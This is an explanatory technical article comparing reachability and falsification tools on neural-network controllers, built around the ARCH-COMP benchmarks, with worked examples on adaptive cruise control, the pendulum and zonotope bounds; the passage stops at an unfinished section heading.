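# Reachability tools and falsification tools on the same neural-network controllers: what the benchmarks show

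## What does each kind of tool try to show about a neural controller?

In a neural network control system, a physical system (the plant) and a neural network (the controller) form a closed loop. The network repeatedly computes the plant's control inputs from its measured state. The plant may be, for example, a car, a pendulum or an aircraft. Developers usually train the network, either by having it imitate an older controller or by reinforcement learning, but good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour from starting states that the training never covered.

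A reachability tool tries to prove that no allowed starting state leads to a violation of a stated requirement. A falsification tool simulates the controlled system many times and searches for a run that violates the requirement. ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verification software, has one category for neural controllers, in which reachability tools compete, and another for falsification.

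### The closed loop and the question

Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe the usual model in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Time is divided into control steps of fixed length. At the start of each step, the network receives the current state x and returns a control input u, which stays constant until the next step begins (sample-and-hold). Within a step, the plant follows the differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u). The model ignores the network's computation time. If nothing outside the loop disturbs the plant, the starting state determines the whole run, including every control input.

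*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) uses a simpler version that represents the state only once per control step. It consists of two equations, u(k) = N(x(k)) for the network and x(k+1) = P(x(k), u(k)) for the plant.

To check such a loop, a tool needs an initial set (the range of starting states), a horizon (the length of run to check) and a requirement. The adaptive cruise control benchmark in the neural category is an example. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) place the lead car between 90 and 110 metres along the road and the following car, which the network controls, between 10 and 11 metres. The following car travels at 30 to 30.2 metres per second and the lead car slightly faster. Then the lead car brakes. For the next 5 seconds, which is 50 control steps of 0.1 seconds, the gap must stay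 at or above 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. At the start, the gap is at least 79 metres and the required distance is about 52. The question is whether the following car keeps the required distance from every one of the infinitely many starting states in the initial set.

Other requirements say that the system must reach a target set. In *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) combine the two forms in what they call the target-avoid problem, in which the system must stay out of an unsafe set for the whole period and be inside a target set at the end.

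The horizon is finite because, as Schilling and Zimmermann proved, no algorithm can decide in general whether such a loop will reach a given set of states in an unlimited number of steps. Their proof needs only a small network of ReLU neurons (a ReLU passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero), with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. The plant only returns the network's output as the next state, and there is a single starting state. This loop can execute, one instruction per step, any program for a two-counter machine, a very primitive computer for which no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program halts. The loop reaches the "stop" state exactly when the program halts, so no algorithm can decide in general whether it will. Chen and Sankaranarayanan also justify a finite horizon on practical grounds, since failures often appear early if at all, and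 a model with uncertain, changing parameters may not be valid for long.

### Proof by over-approximation

The reachable set at a given time is the set of all states the system can be in then, from any start in the initial set. A tool that could compute this set exactly for every moment up to the horizon would only have to check whether it ever contains an unsafe state. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) does this for the restricted case of a linear, discrete-time plant with a ReLU network. The method takes a lot of computation because a ReLU can cut the set in two, and the number of pieces grows quickly from one control step to the next.

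Exact computation is otherwise mostly infeasible. Jafarpour and colleagues call it intractable in general. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) treats the question as undecidable for nonlinear plants, even over a bounded time and regardless of the type of controller.

Reachability tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that certainly contains the reachable set and is usually larger. If this larger set contains no unsafe state at any time up to the horizon, then neither does the reachable set, which proves that the requirement holds for every start. For a requirement to reach a target, the over-approximation must lie wholly inside the target at the relevant time.

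If the over-approximation touches the unsafe states, the system may be able to reach them, or the overlap may consist entirely of states that the calculation added. The computed set looks the same in both cases, so the verdict is "unknown". Chen and Sankaranarayanan also note that these methods yield no concrete counterexample, meaning a specific start (or input signal) whose run violates the requirement. However, if the whole over-approximation lies inside the unsafe set at some moment, a violation is certain, because the over-approximation must contain at least one real state. This rarely helps with a wide initial set, but it is useful for a single starting point.

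### Search by robustness

A falsifier works on single runs and needs a score for each of them. Its users write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for conditions on signals over time. A run either satisfies an STL formula or violates it, but the formula also gives each run a number, the robustness, for the margin by which it does so. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules, which in words come to this:

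- A comparison of the form h(x) ≥ 0 has robustness h(x). For "speed is at most 120", that is 120 minus the speed.
- "Not" flips the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two robustness values, and "or" the larger.
- "Always between times a and b" takes the minimum over the interval, so one bad moment spoils the run.
- "Eventually between times a and b" takes the maximum, so one good moment is enough.

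A positive result means that the run satisfies the requirement and a negative one that it violates it.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate the rules with a car that has an automatic transmission and no neural network. The requirement is that the speed never exceeds 120 during the first 20 seconds, so the robustness of a run is 120 minus the peak speed in that period. The car starts at rest, and the search is over ten numbers, seven throttle values and three brake values, which are spread over 50 seconds with interpolation in between. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a peak of 119.6 within the period and a robustness of +0.42. The car exceeds 120 a moment later, when the requirement no longer applies. Full throttle at all seven points gives a robustness of −0.21, which makes the run a counterexample.

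A neural benchmark from the falsification category nests the two time operators. A network controls the position of a levitating magnet, which has to follow a changing reference position. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, require that whenever the magnet is off its reference by more than a tolerance, at any time from second 1 to second 37, it gets back within the tolerance in at most two seconds and then stays there for one second. The tolerance is 0.005 plus 3% of the reference value. Write d(t) for the tolerance minus the magnet's distance from the reference, so that d is positive while the magnet is close enough. By the rules above, the robustness of a run is

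min over t in [1, 37] of max{ d(t), max over s in [t, t+2] of min over r in [s, s+1] of d(r) }.

The innermost minimum is the value at the worst moment of a one-second stay, and the maximum around it is that value for the best start time. Because of the d(t) on the left, the stay isn't required at moments when the magnet is already close enough. The outer minimum is the value at the worst moment of the run. The latest time that matters is 37 + 2 + 1 = 40 seconds, which is the benchmark's horizon.

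This score turns falsification into an optimisation problem. The falsifier searches for a starting state and input signal that make the robustness as small as possible, and stops as soon as it is negative. The minima and maxima taken in computing the score make it a jagged function with many local low points, so falsifiers mostly use search methods that need no derivatives.

### What each verdict is worth

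Both kinds of tool can be seen as bounding the same number, the smallest robustness over all allowed runs. The requirement holds if this number is positive and is violated if it is negative. A falsification tool simulates runs, and the robustness of any one run is an upper bound on the minimum, so a single run with negative robustness is a counterexample. A reachability tool over-approximates the set of reachable states. The worst state in this larger set is at least as bad as the worst reachable state, which gives a lower bound, and a positive lower bound proves that the requirement holds. If the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive, the two results don't settle whether the requirement holds.

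Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania teach students that a "safe" verdict from a set-based over-approximation is reliable, and so is an "unsafe" verdict from a simulation. An "unsafe" verdict from an over-approximation or a "safe" verdict from a simulation may be wrong.

NNV's workflow has the same asymmetry. According to Tran and colleagues, its over-approximate analysis can return only "safe" or "uncertain". If the result is "uncertain", NNV runs a falsifier, which in their cruise control study simulates 1,000 random inputs from the input set. If any run violates the safety property, NNV returns "unsafe"; otherwise it returns "unknown". Only the exact analysis can return both "safe" and "unsafe" without a falsifier.

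An unsuccessful search proves little. In the falsification category, each tool gets ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations in each. Khandait and colleagues also ran plain random sampling under these rules. With freely chosen piecewise continuous inputs, it never found a violation of the automatic transmission's 120 speed limit, even though keeping the throttle fully open violates it. Chen and Sankaranarayanan mention a system in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily. In their own small example, which has four modes of behaviour, only 6 of 5,000 random runs entered one particular mode, so almost every run would have missed a violation that occurs only in that mode. Some falsifiers do offer an intermediate result. Part-X, one of the search methods in the competition, estimates statistically how likely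 it is that violating inputs exist, though this still falls short of a proof.

A simulated violation also needs a qualification, because simulators solve differential equations approximately, and a run that barely crosses the limit might do so only because of numerical error. Two reachability tools guard against this by using the exception for single starting points. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the tool CORA first tries random simulations, and if one violates the requirement, it repeats that run with set-based analysis, since simulations "are not sound". JuliaReach likewise picks one starting point and computes a validated set around its run. Both tools can therefore show that a controller fails as rigorously as they show that it is safe.

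### A one-dimensional example

Even a system with one state variable can produce an "unknown". Let the plant be x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5·u(k) and the controller be u = −x. A network with two ReLU neurons computes this controller exactly, as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). The initial set is [−1, 1], and |x| must never exceed 2.

Substituting the controller into the plant equation gives x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k). The reachable set halves at every control step, from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] to [−0.25, 0.25], so the system always stays safe by a wide margin.

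Interval arithmetic computes the same steps by replacing each variable with its range. For x in [−1, 1], the network's exact output range is [−1, 1]. The plant adds half of this to the range of x, which gives [−1, 1] + [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5]. In the second step, u lies in [−1.5, 1.5] and the state in [−2.25, 2.25]. Each step multiplies the interval's width by 1.5, while the real system halves it, so after k steps the interval is 3^k times too wide. The calculation still proves the requirement after one step, but after two the interval extends past the limit of 2, so the verdict is unknown.

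Each operation is correct, but the bounds are too loose because the calculation treats x and u as independent. The upper end of 1.5 combines x = 1 with u = 1, but at x = 1 the network outputs −1. This is the dependency problem. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) illustrates it with x − x, which is always 0, although interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] for x in [0, 1]. The problem also occurs inside networks, and *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes it as common in methods that pass bounds through a calculation step by step, because they treat each occurrence of a variable as a separate variable.

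The overlap at step 2 cannot count as evidence of danger, because the interval calculation gives the same numbers for the good controller and for a faulty one with the sign reversed. Both controllers have the same range of outputs. With the faulty controller, u = x, the state grows by half at every step, so a run from x = 1 goes to 1.5 and then to 2.25, a real violation. One simulation from the edge of the initial set is therefore enough to distinguish the two controllers.

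On the good controller, however, the falsifier finds no counterexample. The robustness of a run is the smallest value of 2 − |x| along it, which is 2 − |x(0)| because |x| only shrinks. The minimum robustness is therefore 1, for runs that start at 1 or −1. A good optimiser finds this minimum at once but cannot prove that nothing lower exists, so it keeps searching until its budget runs out. Over two control steps, the interval calculation gives a lower bound of 2 − 2.25 = −0.25 on the robustness, and the search gives an upper bound of 1. Because zero lies between these bounds, the tools produce neither a proof nor a counterexample, even though the system is safe.

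Jafarpour and colleagues give a similar example in continuous time, with two state variables and the linear controller u = −3x₁ − 3x₂. The plant is stable without the controller, which is there to bring it to rest faster. They look for a box around the rest point that no run can leave. An analysis that uses only the controller's output range finds no such box, because at each side of the box it must allow for the input that the controller would give at the opposite side, and that input pushes the state out. They say this approach treats controllers "as adversaries". When they instead substitute the controller's formula into the plant equation, as in the halving calculation above, every box whose half-width in x₁ is between 0.5 and 2.5 times its half-width in x₂ qualifies. A real network has no formula that is so easy to substitute, and much of the design of reachability tools goes into preserving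 the link between x and u at least approximately.

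## Which neural controllers are in the benchmark suites, and do both kinds of tool run them?

In 2026, ARCH-COMP's reachability category had twelve benchmark problems with neural controllers, and its falsification category had two. No controller appeared in both categories, and no tool entered both. No dedicated falsification tool ran on the twelve reachability problems, but two of the reachability tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, did some simple searching on them by random simulation.

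### A competition without a ranking

ARCH-COMP started in 2017 alongside a yearly workshop on the verification of continuous and hybrid systems. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden switches, as when a car changes gear. *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, by Abate, Althoff and colleagues, describes the format. Researchers register with one of several groups. Each group has a leader, agrees on its benchmarks and rules by consensus, and publishes its own report. Participants propose the problems and may tune their tool's settings for each one before submitting results.

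In competitions for ordinary software, such as SV-COMP, the organisers instead run each tool on problems its developers have not seen. Abate and colleagues prefer the friendlier format because tools for continuous systems have many settings, such as the time step or the precision with which they describe a set, and choosing them well takes expertise. The results therefore show what a tool can do when its developers run it, and a newcomer may get worse results. Running time and memory matter less than whether a tool can solve an interesting problem at all. The workshop audience awards the only prizes, voting for a winner in each group and for the most impressive result overall.

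The category for neural controllers dates from 2019. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019) covers three tools (NNV, Sherlock and Verisig) and five problems, and it doesn't rank the tools because the problems were so diverse and the category was new. The category had ten problems by 2022 and later twelve. Manzanas Lopez et al. (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 AINNCS*, report the results of five tools on those twelve. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, again cover five tools, on the same twelve problems. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) kept these problems because several remain open, and they cover four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach). NNV was absent for the first time. Since 2023, all tools in this category have run on the same hardware.

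The falsification category began in 2017 with one tool and one model and had eight tools in 2026. Participants run the experiments on their own machines and submit the inputs that produced each violation. An organiser then checks whether those inputs violate the requirement. The competition has no comparable check for proofs. According to Abate and colleagues, checking a safety certificate for a continuous system can be as hard as the original problem, and the competition has so far not used certificates. Instead, participants judge from plots whether the computed sets are plausible, and anyone can inspect the submitted code. Khandait and colleagues name no winner for 2026 because the falsifiers differ so much in method and not all of them support every problem.

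### The twelve problems for reachability tools

All twelve problems use feedforward networks, which pass signals from input to output and keep no memory of earlier inputs. Two entries in a table cell mean that the benchmark has two versions.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | Hidden layers × neurons | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 of 0.1 s | 5 × 20 | Keep a safe distance from the car ahead |
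| TORA (a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight) | 4 | 20 of 1 s; 10 of 0.5 s | 3 × 100; 3 × 20 | Stay in a box for 20 s; reach a target within 5 s |
| Unicycle (a simple car model) | 4 | 50 of 0.2 s | 1 × 500 | Reach a target within 10 s |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | 3, plus the previous advisory | 10 of 1 s | Nine networks of 5 × 20 | Stay over 100 feet above or below the other aircraft |
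| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 of 0.05 s | 2 × 25 | Angle between 0 and 1 from 0.5 s to 1 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 20 of 0.05 s; 20 of 0.02 s | 2 × 25 | Keep angles and angular velocities in a box |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 of 0.1 s | 100, 100 and 20 | Keep sideways position and three angles within ±1 |
| Attitude control (a rotating rigid body) | 6 | 30 of 0.1 s | 3 × 64 | Avoid an unsafe box |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 of 0.1 s | 3 × 64 | Bring altitude to 0.94–1.06 and hold it there |
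| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 of 1 s | 2 × 256 | Obey a speed limit that rises with distance from the target |
| Navigation | 4 | 30 of 0.2 s | 2 × 64 | Avoid an obstacle and be in the goal region at 6 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 of 0.02 s | At most 5 layers and 1,000 neurons in all | Position, angle and angular velocity within ±0.001 from 8 s to 10 s |

Some of these network sizes come from JuliaReach's documentation, which has a page for each problem. The page *Inverted Two-Link Pendulum* covers the double pendulum, and the documentation also lists the layers of the airplane network. The sources differ on the sizes for TORA. Sasaki and colleagues report 20 neurons in each hidden layer of the two controllers for the 5-second task, whereas JuliaReach's *Translational Oscillations by a Rotational Actuator (TORA)* gives 100 for all three controllers.

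The twelve benchmarks make 23 instances. TORA has three controllers, the double pendulum and the navigation task have two each, and VerticalCAS has eight instances. In VerticalCAS, a network advises the pilot once a second to climb, descend or do nothing, and the pilot may follow the advice with one of several accelerations. Few tools can track every possible choice, so the group allows tools to use either the middle acceleration or the worst one. Combining each option with four initial climb rates gives the eight instances.

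The networks are small, and their structure partly reflects what the tools could handle. In 2019, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues proposed a set of such problems in *Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. Their networks had ReLU neurons in the hidden layers and a linear output, which suited the verification methods of the time. The later suite also has sigmoid and tanh neurons, which follow smooth S-shaped curves. Many of the networks were trained to imitate an existing controller. Sasaki and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only for spacecraft docking and the navigation task. The navigation task has two networks, to test whether training can make a controller easier to verify. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, while for the other the developers updated the weights on whole sets of states instead of single points.

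How close the system comes to a violation also varies by problem. In the docking task, the speed limit is 0.2 metres per second plus 0.002054 times the distance from the target in metres. At the nearest starting position, 70 metres from the target along both axes, the limit is about 0.403 metres per second. The fastest starting speed is about 0.396, so the worst start is within 2% of the limit before the network acts. JuliaReach's *Spacecraft Docking* uses a smaller initial set, with starting velocities at most half the original size.

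### Adaptive cruise control in full

The cruise control problem goes back to an example from MathWorks, the company that makes the simulation software Simulink. For each of the two cars, let x be the position, v the speed, a the acceleration and c the commanded acceleration. Both cars then obey the same equations:

dx/dt = v

dv/dt = a

da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001·v²

In the third equation, the terms −2a + 2c make the actual acceleration approach the commanded one with a lag of about half a second. The v² term is air drag, which lowers the steady acceleration by only 0.045 metres per second squared at 30 metres per second.

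The network controls only the following car. Its five inputs are the target speed (30), the desired time gap (1.4 seconds), the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference between the two cars' speeds. Only the last three change during a run. The network outputs the command c, which stays constant for 0.1 seconds. JuliaReach's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)* has two networks for this task, one with ReLU neurons and one with tanh neurons.

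The lead car starts at 90 to 110 metres with a speed of 32 to 32.2 metres per second, and the following car at 10 to 11 metres with a speed of 30 to 30.2. Both accelerations are zero at first. From time zero, the lead car's command is c = −2. For the next 5 seconds, or 50 control steps, the cars must satisfy

x_lead − x_follow ≥ 10 + 1.4·v_follow.

The right-hand side is the safe distance. Moving the speed term to the left gives x_lead − x_follow − 1.4·v_follow ≥ 10. This condition is linear in the state variables, so a single flat boundary separates safe states from unsafe ones. Such a boundary is convenient for tools that compute with sets.

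The following car can meet the requirement over this horizon without braking. If it held its speed from the worst start, with the cars 79 metres apart, the equations give a gap of about 67 metres after 5 seconds, when the safe distance would be about 52 metres. The car would first get too close after about 6.6 seconds. A proof over 50 control steps rules out serious mistakes, such as hard acceleration towards the lead car, but it is weak evidence that the network brakes in time.

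### The single pendulum in full

The single pendulum has only two state variables. A ball of mass m sits at the end of a massless rod of length L, and a motor applies a torque T to the rod. With θ for the angle from the upright position in radians, g for gravity and f for friction, the equation of motion is

d²θ/dt² = (g/L)·sin θ + (T − f·dθ/dt)/(m·L²).

The benchmark sets m and L to 0.5, g to 1 and f to 0, which reduces the equation to

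d²θ/dt² = 2·sin θ + 8·T.

The state consists of θ and the angular velocity dθ/dt. Every 0.05 seconds, the network receives both and returns a torque. According to JuliaReach's *Inverted Pendulum*, the network has two hidden layers of 25 ReLU neurons. JuliaReach represents sample-and-hold by treating the torque as a third variable whose derivative is zero.

At the start, θ is between 1 and 1.175 radians (about 57 to 67 degrees) and the angular velocity is between 0 and 0.2, so the pendulum is leaning far over and may still be falling. From 0.5 seconds to 1 second, θ must stay between 0 and 1. The network therefore has ten control steps to bring the pendulum into this range and must keep it there for ten more. At the largest initial angle and velocity, gravity accelerates the pendulum outwards at about 1.8 radians per second squared. A constant torque of about −0.5 would bring θ back to 1 at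 almost exactly 0.5 seconds.

This problem has far less slack than cruise control. JuliaReach's documentation includes a second version in which the starting angle can be as large as 1.2. The controller fails in that version because the angle in a run from the new corner is still above 1 at the deadline. The benchmark's initial set therefore ends within 0.025 radians of a start that violates the requirement, and a tool can prove the original version only if its over-approximation adds very little at that edge.

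### The neural models in the falsification category

Khandait and colleagues list eight families of models, but only the levitating magnet and the steam condenser have a neural controller. Most of the others, including an automatic transmission, a fuel control system, a chain of five cars and a pacemaker, have conventional controllers. One family consists of five synthetic models that researchers trained on recorded inputs and outputs, but each replaces a whole system rather than its controller.

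The magnet model, called NN in the competition, derives from another MathWorks example. The falsifier varies the reference position that the magnet has to follow, not the starting state. The reference can take values between 1 and 3 during a 40-second run. The competition allows two input formats. In the first, the reference may jump as long as the jumps are at least 3 seconds apart. In the second, it has exactly three constant segments.

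The basic requirement is the settling rule from the robustness example, which gives the magnet two seconds to return to within 0.005 plus 3% of its reference. One variant, labelled β = 0.04, raises the 3% to 4%, which widens the tolerance at a reference of 2 from 0.065 to 0.085. This makes the requirement easier for the controller to meet and violations harder for a falsifier to find.

The variant NNx has a different requirement and keeps the reference between 1.95 and 2.05. It combines three conditions on the first three seconds:

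- At some moment in the first second, the position exceeds 3.2.
- Starting at some time between 1 and 1.5 seconds, the position stays between 1.75 and 2.25 for half a second.
- From second 2 to second 3, the position stays between 1.825 and 2.175.

Together, the three conditions require a large overshoot followed by quick settling. A run that breaks any one of them is a counterexample, so a magnet violates the requirement if it overshoots too little or settles too late.

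The steam condenser (SC) cools steam back into water. Its controller is a recurrent network, which keeps an internal memory between steps. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 until the run ends at second 35. The falsifier controls one input, which may vary only between 3.99 and 4.01. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) also uses a condenser model for falsification, in which the input is the steam flow in kilograms per second. The stricter of the two formats divides the input into 20 constant segments of 1.75 seconds. Inputs before second 30 can also affect whether the requirement is met, through the condenser's state and the network's memory.

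### Why the two suites do not overlap

The two groups pose their problems in different forms. In the neural category, participants receive the plant's equations (for example, as MATLAB functions), the network as an ONNX file (a common exchange format for neural networks), a box of starting states, and a requirement in plain text. Falsifiers mostly work with Simulink models, which are executable block diagrams. Their requirements are STL formulas, and they usually search over an input signal that changes during the run.

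It would be easier to run falsifiers on the reachability problems than to run reachability tools on the falsification problems. A falsifier only needs to simulate the system, and anyone who has the equations and the network file can write a simulator. The search would also be low-dimensional, because none of the twelve problems has more than six starting values that vary. Six of the quadrotor's twelve state variables start at exactly zero, as do six of the airplane's. The only other values to search over would be the small disturbance in the unicycle problem and the pilot's choices in VerticalCAS. By comparison, the condenser has 20 values to choose in the stricter input format. The main obstacle for falsifiers therefore seems to be the work of setting the problems up.

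The magnet and the condenser are harder for reachability tools to handle. Someone would have to translate their Simulink diagrams into equations. The condenser's network is also recurrent, which puts it outside the neural category because Sasaki and colleagues define that category in terms of feedforward networks.

The input signals are also difficult to represent in reachability analysis. According to Abate and colleagues, the usual method is to let an unknown input take any value from a fixed set at any time. For the magnet, this would let the reference jump between 1 and 3 continually, although the competition permits only a few jumps. A magnet that needs up to two seconds to settle could hardly follow such a reference, so the requirement would probably fail for reasons unrelated to the original problem. In the format with three constant stretches, a tool could instead treat the three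 values as extra state variables with zero derivative, as JuliaReach does with the pendulum's torque, and switch between them at the set times.

The requirements would also need translation. Most of those in the neural category are that the system must stay in one region, avoid another or reach a target, but the magnet's requirement has one time limit nested inside another. Abate and colleagues note that a tool can turn more complex requirements into a plain safety problem by adding an observer, a small automaton that runs alongside the system and enters an error state if the run violates the requirement. This makes the problem larger because the analysis must also track the observer's state.

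One falsification model, a ground collision avoidance system for an F-16 fighter, is already close to a reachability problem. It has 16 continuous variables and no input signal, so the search covers only ranges for the initial roll, pitch and yaw. The altitude must stay above zero for 15 seconds. But the controller is a finite-state machine that switches between manoeuvres, not a neural network.

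The way the competition works does little to make the suites overlap, because each group's participants choose its problems by consensus and have an interest in problems that their tools can read. Abate and colleagues report that earlier attempts at a common exchange format had little success, and that in practice each tool has its own way of specifying models and requirements.

### Plans that could narrow the gap

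Sasaki and colleagues want a standard format for their problems. One option is to model it on VNN-LIB, an existing format for stating properties of neural networks on their own. The closed-loop version would specify the initial set and whether the system must stay safe, reach a target or avoid a region. They also suggest a single file that covers the connection between network and plant, the length of a control step and the requirement. This second idea is more useful for falsification, because a program could automatically build a simulator from such a file if the file also contained the plant's equations or a reference to them.

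In the falsification category, Khandait and colleagues plan to extend the rules to models written in Python and to admit tools that do not work with Simulink. Converting most of the twelve plants to Python would be a modest task, because each consists of a few lines of equations and Python programs can load ONNX files. Neither group presents its plan as a step towards shared benchmarks, though. The organisers would still have to agree on the same network, initial set and requirement, and the falsification group would have to extend its validation software, which does not yet support the F-16 or the synthetic models.

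### Reinforcement learning tasks on both sides

Falsification research also has neural benchmarks outside ARCH-COMP. Song and colleagues collected nine Simulink systems with conventional controllers and used reinforcement learning to train neural replacements. The systems include lane keeping, automatic parking, a rocket landing, a chemical reactor, a wind turbine, the steam condenser and adaptive cruise control.

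Both lines of research use cruise control as a task, but they use different networks and study different questions. Sasaki and colleagues connect the network in ARCH-COMP's neural category with model predictive control, a method that repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the plant. Song and colleagues rewarded their network for approaching the set speed and penalised it for coming too close to the lead car. In the ARCH-COMP version, the lead car always brakes in the same way and the starting state is uncertain, whereas in Song and colleagues' version the falsifier chooses the lead car's acceleration as an input signal. Because the systems differ, a proof for one would not contradict a counterexample for the other.

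Cart-pole, in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning and one of the twelve problems for reachability tools. Its run of 500 control steps is by far the longest in that suite. Neither ARCH-COMP's falsification category nor the collection by Song and colleagues includes cart-pole or the inverted pendulum.

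## How does a reachability tool reach a verdict?

A reachability tool moves the whole set of initial states forward one control step at a time. In each step it bounds the network's output over the current set, encloses the plant's motion under every output within those bounds, and checks the requirement. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, call this scheme set propagation and report that most existing methods use it. Every step adds some states that the real system cannot reach, and the tools differ mainly in how they keep that excess small.

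### One control step of cruise control

In the cruise control benchmark, the first control step goes like this:

1. The tool computes the network's inputs from the set of states. At the start, for example, the distance is between 79 and 100 metres and the speed difference between 1.8 and 2.2 metres per second.
2. It passes this set through the network layer by layer. The result is a set that contains every acceleration command the network could give from these states.
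3. It adds the command to the six state variables as a seventh, which stays constant during the step. It then encloses all solutions of the plant equations, which yields one set for the whole 0.1 seconds and a smaller one for the end.
4. It checks the safe distance on the set for the whole period, so that no violation between two readings goes unnoticed.
5. It drops the command variable and starts the next step from the set for the end of the period.

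After 50 such rounds without a failed check, the tool returns "verified". *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) describes this loop for CORA, and JuliaReach follows the same order. When the requirement concerns a single moment, a tool can check the smaller end set instead, as JuliaReach does for the unicycle, which reaches its target only at the last moment.

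The plant equations show how an overestimate in step 2 builds up. Suppose the upper bound on the command is 1 metre per second squared too high. After one control step, the computed acceleration is up to 0.18 metres per second squared too high and the computed speed up to 0.009 metres per second too high, which hardly matters. But if the same excess recurs in all 50 steps, the computed worst case after 5 seconds has the car going 4.5 metres per second too fast and about 10 metres too close to the lead car. The higher speed also raises the safe distance by 6 metres, so the total error is about 16 metres, more than the 15 metres of slack that a car holding its speed would have left.

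### Relaxing the activation functions

A network layer first computes weighted sums, which most of the set types below can represent exactly. The error comes from the activation functions. A ReLU adds no error if its input range lies entirely on one side of zero, because it then either passes the input on or returns zero. If the range crosses zero, the tool replaces the ReLU's graph with a simpler region that contains it.

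Take an input x between −1 and 2. The usual method for zonotopes (a set type defined below) encloses the graph between two parallel lines. For a range from l to u, their slope is u/(u − l), here 2/3, and the output becomes 2x/3 + 1/3 with an error of ±1/3. At x = 0 the ReLU returns exactly 0, but the relaxation allows anything from 0 to 2/3. The area between the bounds is a rough measure of how much a relaxation lets in:

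| Relaxation of a ReLU on [−1, 2] | Lower bound | Upper bound | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel lines | 2x/3 | 2x/3 + 2/3 | 2 |
| Lines with different slopes | x | 2x/3 + 2/3 | 1.5 |
| Triangle | the larger of 0 and x | 2x/3 + 2/3 | 1 |
| Quadratic curve | (2/9)(x + 1)² − 2/9 | (2/9)(x + 1)² + 1/8 | 1.04 |

The lower line is valid with any slope between 0 and 1. A slope of 1 works well here because most of the range is positive. Some tools search for the best slope by gradient descent. The quadratic curve comes from Kochdumper and colleagues, who find it very precise when zero is near the middle of the range and less precise when one end is much further from zero than the other.

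Sigmoid and tanh neurons are curved everywhere, so they always cause some error. Kochdumper and colleagues fit a quadratic to ten points on the curve, then bound the error of the fit by sampling it densely and allowing for how much it can change between samples.

### Enclosing the plant's motion

Moving a set of states forward in time is close to a solved problem for a linear plant. Many tools extend this to nonlinear plants by replacing the equations with a linear approximation, moving the set with that, and then enlarging it by a bound on the approximation error (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2025, *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*).

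In cruise control the only nonlinear term is the air drag, 0.0001·v². For speeds between 30 and 30.2, a straight line misses v² by at most 0.01, so the error in the drag term is about a millionth. Nearly all the excess in this benchmark must come from the network and from its connection to the plant. The error is larger in the single pendulum, where a straight line through sin θ, for starting angles between 1 and 1.175, leaves an error of up to 0.007 radians per second squared in the acceleration. Such errors grow with the square of the set's width.

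### Keeping the link between state and control

The third source of excess is the dependency problem, in which a calculation does not record which control input belongs to which state. Zonotopes are a simple remedy. A zonotope consists of a centre and fixed vectors called generators. Each generator has a factor that can take any value from −1 to 1, and every choice of factors gives one point of the set.

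The initial set for cruise control is a zonotope with four generators. At its centre, the lead car is at 100 metres and the following car is at 10.5 metres, travelling at 30.1 metres per second. The generators vary the lead car's position by up to 10 metres, the following car's position by up to 0.5 metres, and each car's speed by up to 0.1 metres per second. With the set in this form, the safety check takes little computation. At the centre, the gap minus 1.4 times the following car's speed is 47.36. The generators can lower this by at most 10 + 0.5 + 0.14, to 36.72, which is above the required minimum of 10.

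To see the link at work, take again the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5·u(k) with the controller u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x, and start from [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic made this set half as large again at every step, although the real one halves. With parallel lines on [−1, 1], ReLU(x) becomes x/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4, and ReLU(−x) becomes −x/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4. Their difference gives u = −x ± 1/2. Because x still appears in this expression as x, it partly cancels in the plant equation:

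x(k+1) = x + 0.5·(−x ± 1/2) = 0.5·x ± 0.25.

The new set is [−0.75, 0.75]. Each later step also shrinks the set by a quarter, so the proof holds for any horizon.

The zonotope's range for u alone is [−1.5, 1.5], wider than the exact [−1, 1] from interval arithmetic. A tool that passed on only this range would get [−1.75, 1.75] for the next state, which is wider than the result from plain intervals. In a closed loop, keeping the link between u and the state can therefore matter more than having a tight range for u.

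### Why the errors compound

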